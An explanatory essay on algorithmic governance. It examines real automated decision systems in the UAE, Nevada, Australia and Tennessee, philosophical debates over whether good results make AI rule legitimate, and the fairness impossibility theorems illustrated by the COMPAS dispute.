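# Can an AI system be trusted to govern by reasoning alone? How to judge an automated decision-maker

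## What it means for a machine to govern

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to make or shape decisions that bind people, especially decisions by the state. Much of it is old and unremarkable. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* describes a range from programs that calculate a payment using a formula in a statute to programs that use machine learning to predict and deliberate. Governments have lately been moving toward the second kind. In September 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI adviser to its ministers, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that by November the country was planning to transform half of its government operations with AI within two years. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. Both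 supporters and opponents of such steps need a way to tell whether the system governs well.

Scholars often define the subject more broadly. *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) includes any rule-based coordination that relies on complex computation, such as filtering social media posts. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) has a definition closer to binding decisions, in which governing means settling, applying and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. The governor is then the automated decision-maker, whatever its technique, and the governed are the people its decisions bind.

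### Advice, decisions and review

Software can have one of three roles in an official decision. It may only advise, as in the Emirati system, where 32 AI assistants assess policies and legislation and send recommendations to ministers, who decide. It may produce a decision that an official can overrule, as in Nevada, where an AI system drafts rulings on unemployment benefits and a state employee has to sign them. Or it may decide without human review. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a ... Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system on Interstate 24 near Nashville that resets speed limits every 30 seconds. It made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, far too many for anyone to check.

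In practice, these positions are hard to tell apart. Australia funds home care for older people by sorting them into classification levels, and on paper a human official, the assessment delegate, makes each classification. But an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that the delegate must follow the method the rules prescribe. An assessor who thinks the resulting level is wrong cannot change it, so the human signature adds nothing. Even where officials have the power to overrule the machine, Vinge and Fjaestad argue in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), individual employees often find it difficult or impossible to reject what it proposes, which makes the distinction between deciding and supporting a decision meaningless. Katzenbach and Ulbricht raise the same worry about police officers whose patrols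 follow a computer's forecast of crime.

Some legislators have written rules that cover automated advice as well as automated decisions. Min notes in *The ADM moment* that from 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must disclose their use of programs that make, or "substantially contribute to", significant decisions about people. To tell whether a system advises or decides in practice, we would need to know how often officials depart from its output and what happens to them when they do.

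### Four kinds of governor

The simplest governor applies *fixed rules*. People write the rules, programmers translate them into code, and the software applies them the same way every time. Australia's home-care tool works this way. An assessor visits or telephones an older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances, and a "rules-based algorithm" then assigns the funding level (Australian National Audit Office, *Aged care single assessment system*). The translation into code can still go wrong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that where a policy is vague, programmers settle it themselves, without having been given the authority to make policy.

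A *statistical score* comes from data instead. The software looks through past cases for patterns that predict some outcome, such as a new offence or an unpaid loan, and gives each new person a number. The best-known government use is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used to inform decisions about holding defendants before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. Somebody has to turn the score into a decision by choosing how high it must be before it counts against a defendant. Lazar observes that if Northpointe told its engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another, the effect could spread across dozens of jurisdictions.

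A *planner* sets rules, taxes or shares for a group and receives a score for the result. Engineers usually train planners by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning: the program acts in a simulated world, receives the score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise it. The Interstate 24 system learned this way in a traffic simulator before it took over 67 speed-limit controllers along 17 miles of road. Its objective, meaning the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, has three parts:

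$$r = w_a a + w_s s + w_m m$$

Here *a* penalises a high limit posted in congested traffic, *s* encourages a smooth step-down in speed ahead of a queue, and *m* encourages high limits when the road is clear. The engineers chose the weights *w*, which set how much each part counts. The US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 miles per hour between neighbouring signs. The objective encouraged compliance with this rule but did not guarantee it, so the engineers added a filter that removes forbidden options before the program chooses.

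Zhang and colleagues found that the system warned drivers of slowing traffic 14% more accurately than the algorithm it replaced and cut the delay in responding to unexpected congestion by 75%. They also report a 26% fall in the crash rate, but that figure is preliminary and compares one year with another, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed on the road.

*Language models* are AI systems, trained on text, that can reason in words and give reasons for their decisions. Nevada's employment agency has bought one from Google for $2.6 million to use in unemployment appeals. A referee still holds the hearing. The model then processes the evidence and the relevant law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes, and the referee spends another 10 to 30 minutes checking it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.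 The contract requires the model to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. A language model can handle facts that the rules' writers didn't anticipate, but it loses some of the predictability of fixed rules, which Vinge and Fjaestad think generative AI can hardly reproduce.

### Governing by reasoning alone

A system governs by reasoning alone if it works out decisions from a stated aim and the information it already has, without votes, policy trials, complaints or appeals to correct them. This is an extreme case, and none of the systems above quite fits it. The Nashville engineers first ran their program on live traffic data with the signs disconnected, refined it, and only then let it control the road. Nevada's agency tested its model on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong state law and missed some of the documents. Its director says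 both faults are now fixed.

The Australian home-care tool came closer to governing. A Senate hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before it became mandatory in November 2025, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before launch, so correction depended on people requesting reviews. They lodged 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year under the old system. Of the 606 that the department had finalised by early June 2026, it upheld the original decision in 92 and changed it in 132; most of the others were withdrawn or had no legal standing. These figures don't give an error rate, because the people who ask for reviews are the ones who feel wronged, but they do show that at least 132 decisions stood until somebody complained.

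In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Senate also voted for a bill that would restore the override, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

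All this is slow, and frail people live with the wrong level of care in the meantime. Governing by reasoning alone is attractive because a governor that could foresee its mistakes would spare people the harm of discovering them in practice.

### Results, procedure and the right to decide

Whether a machine governs well involves three questions that people often confuse. Lazar calls them the "what", the "how" and the "who" of power: whether the governor uses power for the right ends, uses it in the right way, and has the right to use it at all.

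Among the criteria for results, the narrowest is *accuracy*, or how often the governor gets the facts or the prediction right. Errors can be false positives, which flag someone who should not be flagged, or false negatives, which miss someone who should be, and the two seldom do equal harm. Nevada's 90% requirement counts wrongly refusing a claimant the same as wrongly paying one. It also measures agreement with state workers, who can be wrong. *Welfare* is how well people's lives go as a result of the decisions. A perfectly accurate fraud detector could still make most people worse off if the investigations cost more than the fraud. *Distribution* is who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

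Procedural criteria apply even when a decision turns out well. *Consistency* requires treating like cases alike, and software is usually good at it. But a governor can be consistent and still arbitrary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers and always follows this rule. The coach lacks *reasons*, grounds that connect the decision to its purpose and that other people can examine. Lazar's standard is that explanations should give a reasonably competent citizen what they need to check that those in power are using their power properly. He thinks officials owe these explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person who lost the case.

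*Legality* means that the law authorises the decision and the governor stays within it. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express authority in legislation before a system may make an administrative decision. Even with that authority, some decisions are hard to automate. The Office's *Automated decision making* (2025) lists whether someone is a fit and proper person, whether they made reasonable efforts, and whether an action is in the public interest. A program that answers such questions by preset criteria may decide more consistently but less lawfully, because it may prevent the individual judgement that the law requires.

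*Contestability* is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, and it depends on small details of design. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount how an assessor, filling in an automated form for state-funded care, recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. A human reader would have seen at once that the amputation was relevant, but the form had no field for it.

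The next element is the right to decide, which Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, call legitimacy. Lazar calls it authority and uses "legitimacy" for procedure, a common source of confusion in this literature. Stone and Mittelstadt ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail conditions. Joe might set better ones, but he would still have no right to set them. Some philosophers reply that competence is enough to give someone that right. John Danaher, by contrast, has argued that opaque algorithms can threaten legitimacy even when their decisions are good.

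Two criteria for judging a machine that governs are consent and accountability. *Consent* means that the governed agreed to the arrangement, individually or through democratic institutions. People can rarely consent individually, because they can neither understand nor avoid most of these systems. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, complains that claimants in Nevada cannot opt out. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously more hopeful about democratic authorisation. *Accountability* means that someone answers for a decision and can lose the power to make it. Software can do neither, so the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) places responsibility on the public institutions that design and run the tools.

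### The human baseline

Every governor makes mistakes, so a system's error rate means little until it is compared with the human baseline, which is how well the officials it would replace or assist do the same job. We can't tell whether Nevada's 90% is good without knowing how often two referees given the same file reach the same ruling. The baseline should also include delay. In October 2025, by the Australian National Audit Office's count, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days. Rejecting a system because it is imperfect leaves people with the existing process, which may be worse.

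Comparing an automated system with a single official can set the baseline too low. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make this point in response to defenders of automation who say that human minds are black boxes too. They argue that one person seldom made these decisions alone. A bureaucracy usually made them, with written rules, several people in defined roles, a duty to give reasons and a route of appeal. It had acquired those protections precisely because individual officials are biased and hard to read. Software that beats the average caseworker might still do worse than the caseworker, the supervisor and the appeals tribunal together.

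### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a belief that people hold about a governor, and it can exist with or without trustworthiness, which is a property of the governor itself. A trustworthy governor does its job well, stays within its authority, and would continue to do both if nobody were watching. Stone and Mittelstadt make a parallel point about legitimacy. Public belief can differ from the facts, as it did when Enron and Volkswagen were thought to be upstanding companies before their misconduct was exposed. They expect automated systems to widen this gap because numbers look objective, firms keep their code private, and people stop questioning what they use every day. Officials are no less susceptible than the public. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," the Nevada state senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent.

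Trust still matters because a government can hardly run a system that people refuse to use. But surveys of trust measure opinion, and showing that a system is trustworthy takes other evidence. Philosophical argument can work out which criteria matter and whether one can stand in for another. Mathematical proof can establish that no governor can satisfy certain criteria together. Researchers can use simulations to test policies that would be reckless to try on people, but the results depend on how realistic the simulation's assumptions are. Experiments and surveys show what people will accept, and tests on legal cases compare a machine's reasoning with that of judges on the same facts. Field comparisons with officials come closest to what a government needs to know, though researchers often can't observe outcomes for people who were not released, hired or inspected. Case reports show how systems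 fail, but not how often.

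## Philosophical arguments over whether good results are enough

Pure instrumentalists, as Danaher calls them in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), see procedures as tools for achieving goals such as cutting crime and raising well-being, and they think a procedure grows more legitimate the better it works. On this view, an AI system that reliably made better decisions than the officials it replaced would have all the legitimacy that any decision-maker can have. Pure proceduralists reply that we seldom know the ideal outcome in advance, so we should judge how a decision is made, and especially whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute to it.

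Danaher thinks instrumentalism and proceduralism both lead to odd conclusions. An instrumentalist might have to approve of a court that reached more accurate verdicts by mistreating witnesses, and a proceduralist of a process that treated everyone with respect but plainly led to bad decisions. He thinks both results and procedure matter, and accepts that a society will sometimes have to trade one for the other.

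Political scientists make a similar distinction between three kinds of legitimacy, though they use the word more loosely than to mean the right to decide. *Input legitimacy* comes from people's say in the rules. With a city's waiting list for public housing, for example, residents elect the council that decides whether families with children go ahead of people who have waited longer. *Throughput legitimacy* comes from how officials or software apply those rules, such as whether an applicant can see how many points she has and why, and can get a mistake corrected. *Output legitimacy* comes from the results, such as flats going to the people who need them most.

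An AI system that governed by reasoning alone could produce very good results, apply the rules evenly and publish its reasons. But it would hear no appeals, and the people it governed would have no say beyond any part they had in setting its aim. Philosophers disagree about whether excellent results can make up for that.

### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. As Danaher restates it, the case for epistocracy goes like this:

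1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by whether they reach the better ones.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at knowing which outcomes these are.
3. If there are such people, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the power.
4. So a society's procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite is in charge.

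Estlund regards this conclusion as a threat, and he rejects it by arguing that being right isn't enough to give someone authority over other people. The decision procedure also has to be justifiable to those people by reasons they can find out and understand, and people with superior judgement may not be able to give such reasons. Experts often know more than they can explain, and the public may not understand the explanations they do give.

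Danaher uses the word *algocracy* for rule by machines, a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He uses the word neutrally and doesn't mean that computers seize power. He argues that a legitimate decision procedure must let people participate in it and comprehend it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if people adopted the algorithms for the good reason that they work.

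Danaher argues that if a program picks taxpayers for audit, it isn't enough for them to know that it looks for likely evaders. The state coerces people based on the program's output, and treating them as moral equals means letting them scrutinise the factors it uses. He doesn't ask for a very fine-grained understanding, but he never says how much is enough. This is a real gap, since plenty of citizens couldn't explain how their income tax works now.

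The claim that algorithms reduce comprehension is partly empirical. Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses. People used to stock warehouses by category, but Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers then need the software to plot a route to it. They understand the system's purpose but not how it works. Danaher expects the same in government, because firms and agencies keep their code secret, machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and new programs are built on older ones that other people wrote. This isn't inevitable, because a government could publish a fixed-rules tool in full. The argument therefore applies more strongly to statistical scores and language models.

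### Resistance and accommodation

A government that took the threat seriously could refuse to use such systems. Danaher doubts that anyone could dismantle them all, but his main objection to resistance is moral. Understaffed revenue agencies miss patterns of evasion that software would catch, and the lost tax would have paid for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher stops short of endorsing this, since programmers can write their own biases into code, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem. Refusing to use these systems might therefore make government less fair as well as less effective.

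He then considers four ways to keep the algorithms while restoring participation. The most familiar is human review, which the European Union's 1995 data protection directive already required for many automated decisions. But a reviewer can't assess a process that nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, ordinary people would still depend on specialists to interpret them, and rule by algorithm would become the rule by experts that Estlund objects to.

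Another proposal is to improve human reasoning with drugs or implants. Danaher replies that raising everyone to the level of the cleverest humans wouldn't help with systems that the cleverest humans can't follow. Citizens could also turn cameras and recorders on the officials who watch them, a practice called sousveillance, but that would give citizens data without understanding.

The last proposal is to give everyone an AI assistant. Danaher compares this to chess, where teams of humans and computers were then playing better than either alone. But top-ranked players could handicap such a team because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. People who relied on assistants to understand their government might likewise do best by deferring to them, and would then receive advice but have little part in the decision.

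Danaher concludes, pessimistically, that compulsory review combined with enhancement might work if the enhancement arrives in time. The idea of an assistant has held up better than the others, since language models can now explain an official decision in plain words to anyone who asks. This partly answers his worry about expertise but not his worry about dependence, because a person who can't check the explanation has to trust a second system as well.

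### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) makes the case for putting results first. He defines technocracy as an arrangement in which technical experts choose the policies while citizens or politicians choose the goals. He starts from the premise that policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and that finding these values is the first purpose of politics. He argues that we should then implement whichever policies do best by that standard. If AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and economic and social policy, it should have the power to do so there. Sætra assumes this superiority for the sake of argument and didn't think the AI of 2020 had it.

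To set technical questions aside, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns decisions. The box isn't infallible, but in rigorous tests it significantly outperforms human experts at reaching the goals, and nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how it reasons, even in retrospect. Sætra thinks such a society could come to trust the box and should be willing to use it.

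Some of his examples are modest, such as speed limits that respond to traffic, which the system near Nashville now sets. Others make the division of labour between people and the box harder to maintain. He suggests that AI could run a pandemic response according to a society's tolerance for risk, weighed against economic costs. But people would first have to decide how many infections are worth how many lost jobs, whether an old person's death counts the same as a young person's, and who should bear the losses. To specify the goal well enough for the box to act on it, they would have to settle most of the political questions themselves.

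An article in Diálogo Político (2025) describes choosing criteria and objectives as the genuinely democratic step, and says optimisation is inadequate for it. Sætra agrees that people must make this choice, and hopes that ordinary people would find it easier to take part in politics if it were confined to fundamental values. That hope depends on the list of values being short. If the list is long and full of trade-offs, either people will keep arguing about policy much as before, or the AI system will settle the trade-offs for them.

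### Which objections survive

Sætra tests his proposal against five objections. They fare very differently once we grant that the box delivers.

One objection comes from Aristotle's idea that humans are political animals, who need to take part in politics to live well. If that is true, losing politics makes lives worse, which is itself a bad result. An AI system with the goal of making lives go well would have to count that loss, and might leave some decisions to people for that reason. So if we assume the system gets good results, we have already answered most of this objection. Sætra also observes that few people are politically active now.

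He has a sharper answer to the objection that machines lack morality and so shouldn't make decisions that affect human well-being. Taken literally, the objection would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance. And if a machine's decision is as good as a compassionate person's would have been, it's hard to say what the machine's own compassion would add, though a claimant might still want compassion from whoever delivers bad news.

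People have two reasons to want to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. The first is to check that its results will stay good. In the thought experiment, this is stipulated, but in practice a record of success covers only conditions like those of the tests. Sætra notes that Covid-19 confounded many machine-learning models that had learned from normal behaviour. The second is that people may think a state that coerces them owes them an explanation, which a record of success doesn't provide. Sætra answers that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Danaher had anticipated this reply, arguing that dependence on experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can. Sætra responds that he needs to show only that AI would be no worse than the present arrangement.

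Accountability also remains a problem even when results are good, because a governor with an excellent average still wrongs some people, and they need someone to answer for it. Sætra suggests making the producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to control the machine. The council could compare results with goals and stop the machine if they diverged. But if it couldn't follow the machine's reasoning, it would struggle to tell one family whether refusing their housing application was justified.

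Sætra leaves the objection about the right to rule almost unanswered, partly because he states it in a form that is easy to rebut. He presents it as a prediction that people won't consider a government legitimate if they take no part in it, and he fairly replies that most citizens take little part now. But the objection doesn't depend on what people consider legitimate. He also mentions a dictator who makes the best decisions and still lacks authority because the citizens have no power. He answers this with Hobbes's view that a government becomes legitimate by providing security, and with the instrumentalist view that we need democracy only where it improves outcomes. These are rival theories of legitimacy, and they don't show that the objection is mistaken.

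Stone and Mittelstadt support the objection with an example. Suppose you are a skilled investor and your friend spends on impulse. Even if you care about your friend and would manage the money better, you have no right to manage it. The intuition is strong, but the analogy is imperfect. Your friend can be left to handle the money, even badly, but a city can't let every driver set a personal speed limit. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and an instrumentalist can ask why it shouldn't be whoever decides best.

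They answer that democracy gives citizens equal influence over the common decision, so nobody stands above anybody else. Sætra's box has an odd advantage here. He argues that if no human made it, no particular group would have a reason to object to its rule, because it would raise none of them over the others. Real AI systems have makers, who often want to maximise profits, and he demands robust supervision of these systems. The box's advantage counts only if equal powerlessness is an acceptable kind of equality. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* sorts theories of the state's legitimacy into those based on benefits, on merit and on will. He prefers theories based on will, which require that the will of the state not dominate its members, and among these he favours an approach based on control. A benevolent box that nobody can direct fails that standard, whoever made it.

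Legitimacy doesn't settle whether power should be used. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, yet the need to prevent murder was enough to justify letting it enforce its laws against murder. Similarly, one could argue that we should use the box in an emergency even though it has no right to rule. They also describe a more ordinary solution. Parliaments let insurers set premiums within legal limits without voting on each one, and a parliament could authorise a machine in the same way and withdraw the authority later. The machine's good results would be a reason for people to grant it power, and that grant would give it the right to rule. This removes much of the conflict between Danaher and Sætra, as long as the public can judge the results and take the power back in practice.

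Sætra has sounded more cautious since. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that societies always have some technocracy and some democracy, but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out". According to a University of Oslo page, he thinks people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

### What is wrong with opacity

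In a 2022 reply to Danaher, the philosopher Chomanski agrees that incomprehensible decisions are a problem but thinks they can sometimes be legitimate. Under the weaker principle he prefers, incomprehensibility gives us some reason to think a decision less legitimate, and the government then has to justify the decision.

He begins by showing that being able to understand an algorithm in principle does little to help people. Suppose Springfield must consult residents before it changes a law, and it holds the meeting in a place that only a helicopter can reach. Everyone is free to attend, but few can get there. Publishing the code of a welfare algorithm is similar, because learning to read it takes time and money, and the people most affected by the algorithm often have the least of both.

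Chomanski then turns to the humans whom algorithms would assist or replace. He imagines a Queen Oona who judges criminal cases, and whose verdicts vary with her hunger, her polo team's results and the defendant's looks. She hires a sage who gives opinions but never explains them, and independent auditors find that her verdicts become more accurate. Few of us would want the sage dismissed. If Oona then developed a feel for cases that she couldn't put into words, and became more accurate still, Chomanski thinks we would welcome that too. He argues that we should be equally content if she reached the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagreed, because in both cases she can't explain some of her decisions.

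Human reasons may also be less transparent than they seem. Chomanski cites a 2010 review by Goodman-Delahunty and Sporer, who found that judges' stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what influenced their sentences. In one study of bail, judges said they weighed many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but the prosecutor's recommendation predicted their decisions.

This is damaging if the purpose of reasons is to show us what the judge was thinking. But the law often requires reasons partly so that the losing side can appeal to a higher court and show that the reasons are bad, whether or not they moved the judge. The sage gives no reasons that the losing side could challenge. Chomanski's story also relies on auditors who can establish how often the verdicts are right, and real courts have no such auditors. Where nobody can measure accuracy independently, an opaque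 judge's supposed accuracy is a much weaker reason to trust it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy when it leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights, not by itself. For instance, if an agency hides its reasons for refusing a benefit, the claimant may lose any real chance to appeal, and on this view that loss, rather than the secrecy, would undermine legitimacy. Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers seem not to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. The standards that philosophers developed for human rulers would therefore apply to them with less force, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate would need a different argument.

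The account of why opacity matters is more convincing than the exemption for algorithms. A public agency runs each of the government systems in the previous section, and it keeps its duties whatever tool it uses. In an abstract on the website Private Law Theory, David Gray Grant and his co-authors argue that the people who make decisions owe duties of consideration to those they decide about, and sometimes violate these duties by using opaque automated systems. A parole board that relies on a score it can't interpret may have failed to consider the prisoner properly, even though the score itself has no duties. Volkov's exemption would matter most for a governor that nobody is in charge of, such as Sætra's box.

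### Legitimacy, acceptance and performance

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "legitimacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* opens with the question of whether the concept is primarily descriptive, referring to what people believe about power, or normative, referring to whether the power is justified. Stone and Mittelstadt charge that some writers on automated decisions confuse the right to decide with public acceptance, and others with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. The confusion matters in practice because, if passing a fairness audit made a system legitimate, a company could acquire authority over defendants or claimants by improving its statistics.

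The charge is fair against some writers but too broad to apply to all of them. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that one of the papers they criticise, by Wang and colleagues (2022), treats accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. They also see a use for research on public belief. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (2025) defines legitimacy as the perceived fairness of authorities, organisations and norms. That definition is sensible for a study of opinion, as long as nobody treats a high score as permission to use the tools.

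Brinkmann argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that people can be wrong about whether power is legitimate, because injustice can make it illegitimate and people of average abilities can't always detect injustice. A scoring system that quietly disadvantaged one district could therefore be popular but illegitimate.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also separates legitimacy from performance, but he defines legitimacy by belief. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis because "performance doesn't guarantee recognition". His main evidence is social media. Platforms gave vastly more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a few firms should make the rules. Meta set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its content decisions. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's use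 of power more acceptable but don't explain why the company should have that power.

Abiri cites Stone and Mittelstadt in support, but he uses "legitimacy" in a sense they criticise. He openly adopts a sociological definition, the widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful. Yet he also writes that legitimacy is a question of what right a system has to govern, which no amount of belief can answer. Fu, Xu and Zhang, whom he cites, found that in China the bare forms of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship. By Abiri's definition this made the censors more legitimate, but the finding doesn't establish whether they had the right to censor, which is what legitimacy means for Stone and Mittelstadt.

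Abiri's slogan is true in both senses of "recognition", but each sense needs different support. If recognition means a right to govern, the example of the friend's finances is enough. If it means that people accept the governor, the slogan is a claim about behaviour, and social media doesn't test it well. Many critics think the platforms perform badly, so the platforms' unpopularity doesn't show how people would treat a governor that performed well. Abiri's remedies are worth having in either case. He wants bodies that the public already recognises to make the rules, officials to give reasons in familiar forms, and people to have a real chance to challenge decisions.

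### What these arguments can settle without data

An argument can show that meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee meeting another, and a single imagined case may be enough to show it. If being a skilled investor doesn't give someone a right to a friend's money, then competence alone doesn't always give a right to decide, and lowering a system's error rate won't change that. Arguments can also separate objections that better technology could meet, such as those about mistakes and bias, from objections that require a vote, a law or a court of appeal.

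Philosophical arguments can't show that any actual system would produce the good results they assume. Sætra acknowledges that his paper is void if AI never becomes better than humans at making policy. The arguments also can't establish whether officials understand their own decisions better than they understand a machine's, whether a council could switch off a system that a whole government depended on, or how people would respond to being governed well without being asked. Where intuitions conflict, as they do over equal powerlessness, argument alone may not resolve the disagreement. It also can't quantify how much participation a given gain in accuracy is worth.

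Both sides also tend to treat "good results" as a single quantity that a governor can produce more or less of. Sætra's box takes whatever goals people give it, and he doesn't ask what it should do if the goals can't all be met together. Whether reasonable criteria for a good decision are compatible is a mathematical question.

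## Proofs that criteria of good decisions conflict

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score treated Black and white defendants alike. Each side used a defensible measure of fairness and was right about what that measure showed.

ProPublica's story compared two people the police had booked into jail. The program rated Borden, who is Black and had a juvenile record for misdemeanours, as high risk and Prater, who is white, as low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

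Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
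|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positives: share flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives: share not flagged among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positives and false negatives, while Northpointe based its defence on the predictive value, which was nearly equal for Black and white defendants. Defendants with the same score also reoffended at similar rates, whichever of the two races they belonged to. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that among defendants with a score of seven, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

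The measure that seems natural depends on a person's role in the case. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how often the program flags people like her, while a judge looking at a flag wants to know how often flags are right.

Some critics thought that ProPublica had got its statistics wrong. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, concluded that the report had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS itself. Barenstein (2019) later found, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their sample, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

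### Two theorems

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that by the end of 2016, four groups of scholars working separately had concluded that no score could satisfy both sides. One of the scholars, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, had at first hoped to repair COMPAS.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score estimating the probability that a person has some trait can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. *Calibration within groups* means that of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% have the trait. *Balance for the positive class* means that people who have the trait get the same average score whichever group they belong to. *Balance for the negative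 class* requires the same for people who don't have it.

The argument is short. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its members who have the trait, and *x* the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, the average score across the whole group equals its base rate:

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, so does *p*/(1−*p*), and the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. That means everyone with the trait scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

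Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for systems that either flag a person or don't. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for predictive value. In a group of *n* people, *pn* are true cases, and the system catches *pn*(1−FNR) of them. If 80% of flags are right, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones, and in general there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one. Multiplying gives the number of people flagged wrongly. Dividing that by the (1−*p*)*n* people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

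$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is right or the system catches nobody. This follows from an identity, so it holds for every system, including a human one.

### A worked example

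Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to flag fraudulent claims in two towns with 1,000 claimants each. In the first town 500 claims are fraudulent, and in the second 200 are. These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic easy. In both towns, the program catches 80% of the fraud, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants | 500 | 200 |
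| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Innocent claimants flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

An innocent person in the first town is four times as likely to be investigated as an innocent person in the second. This is because the first town has more fraud, not because the screening there is less careful. With more fraud to catch and the same predictive value, the program mistakenly flags more people in the first town, and it does so among fewer innocent people.

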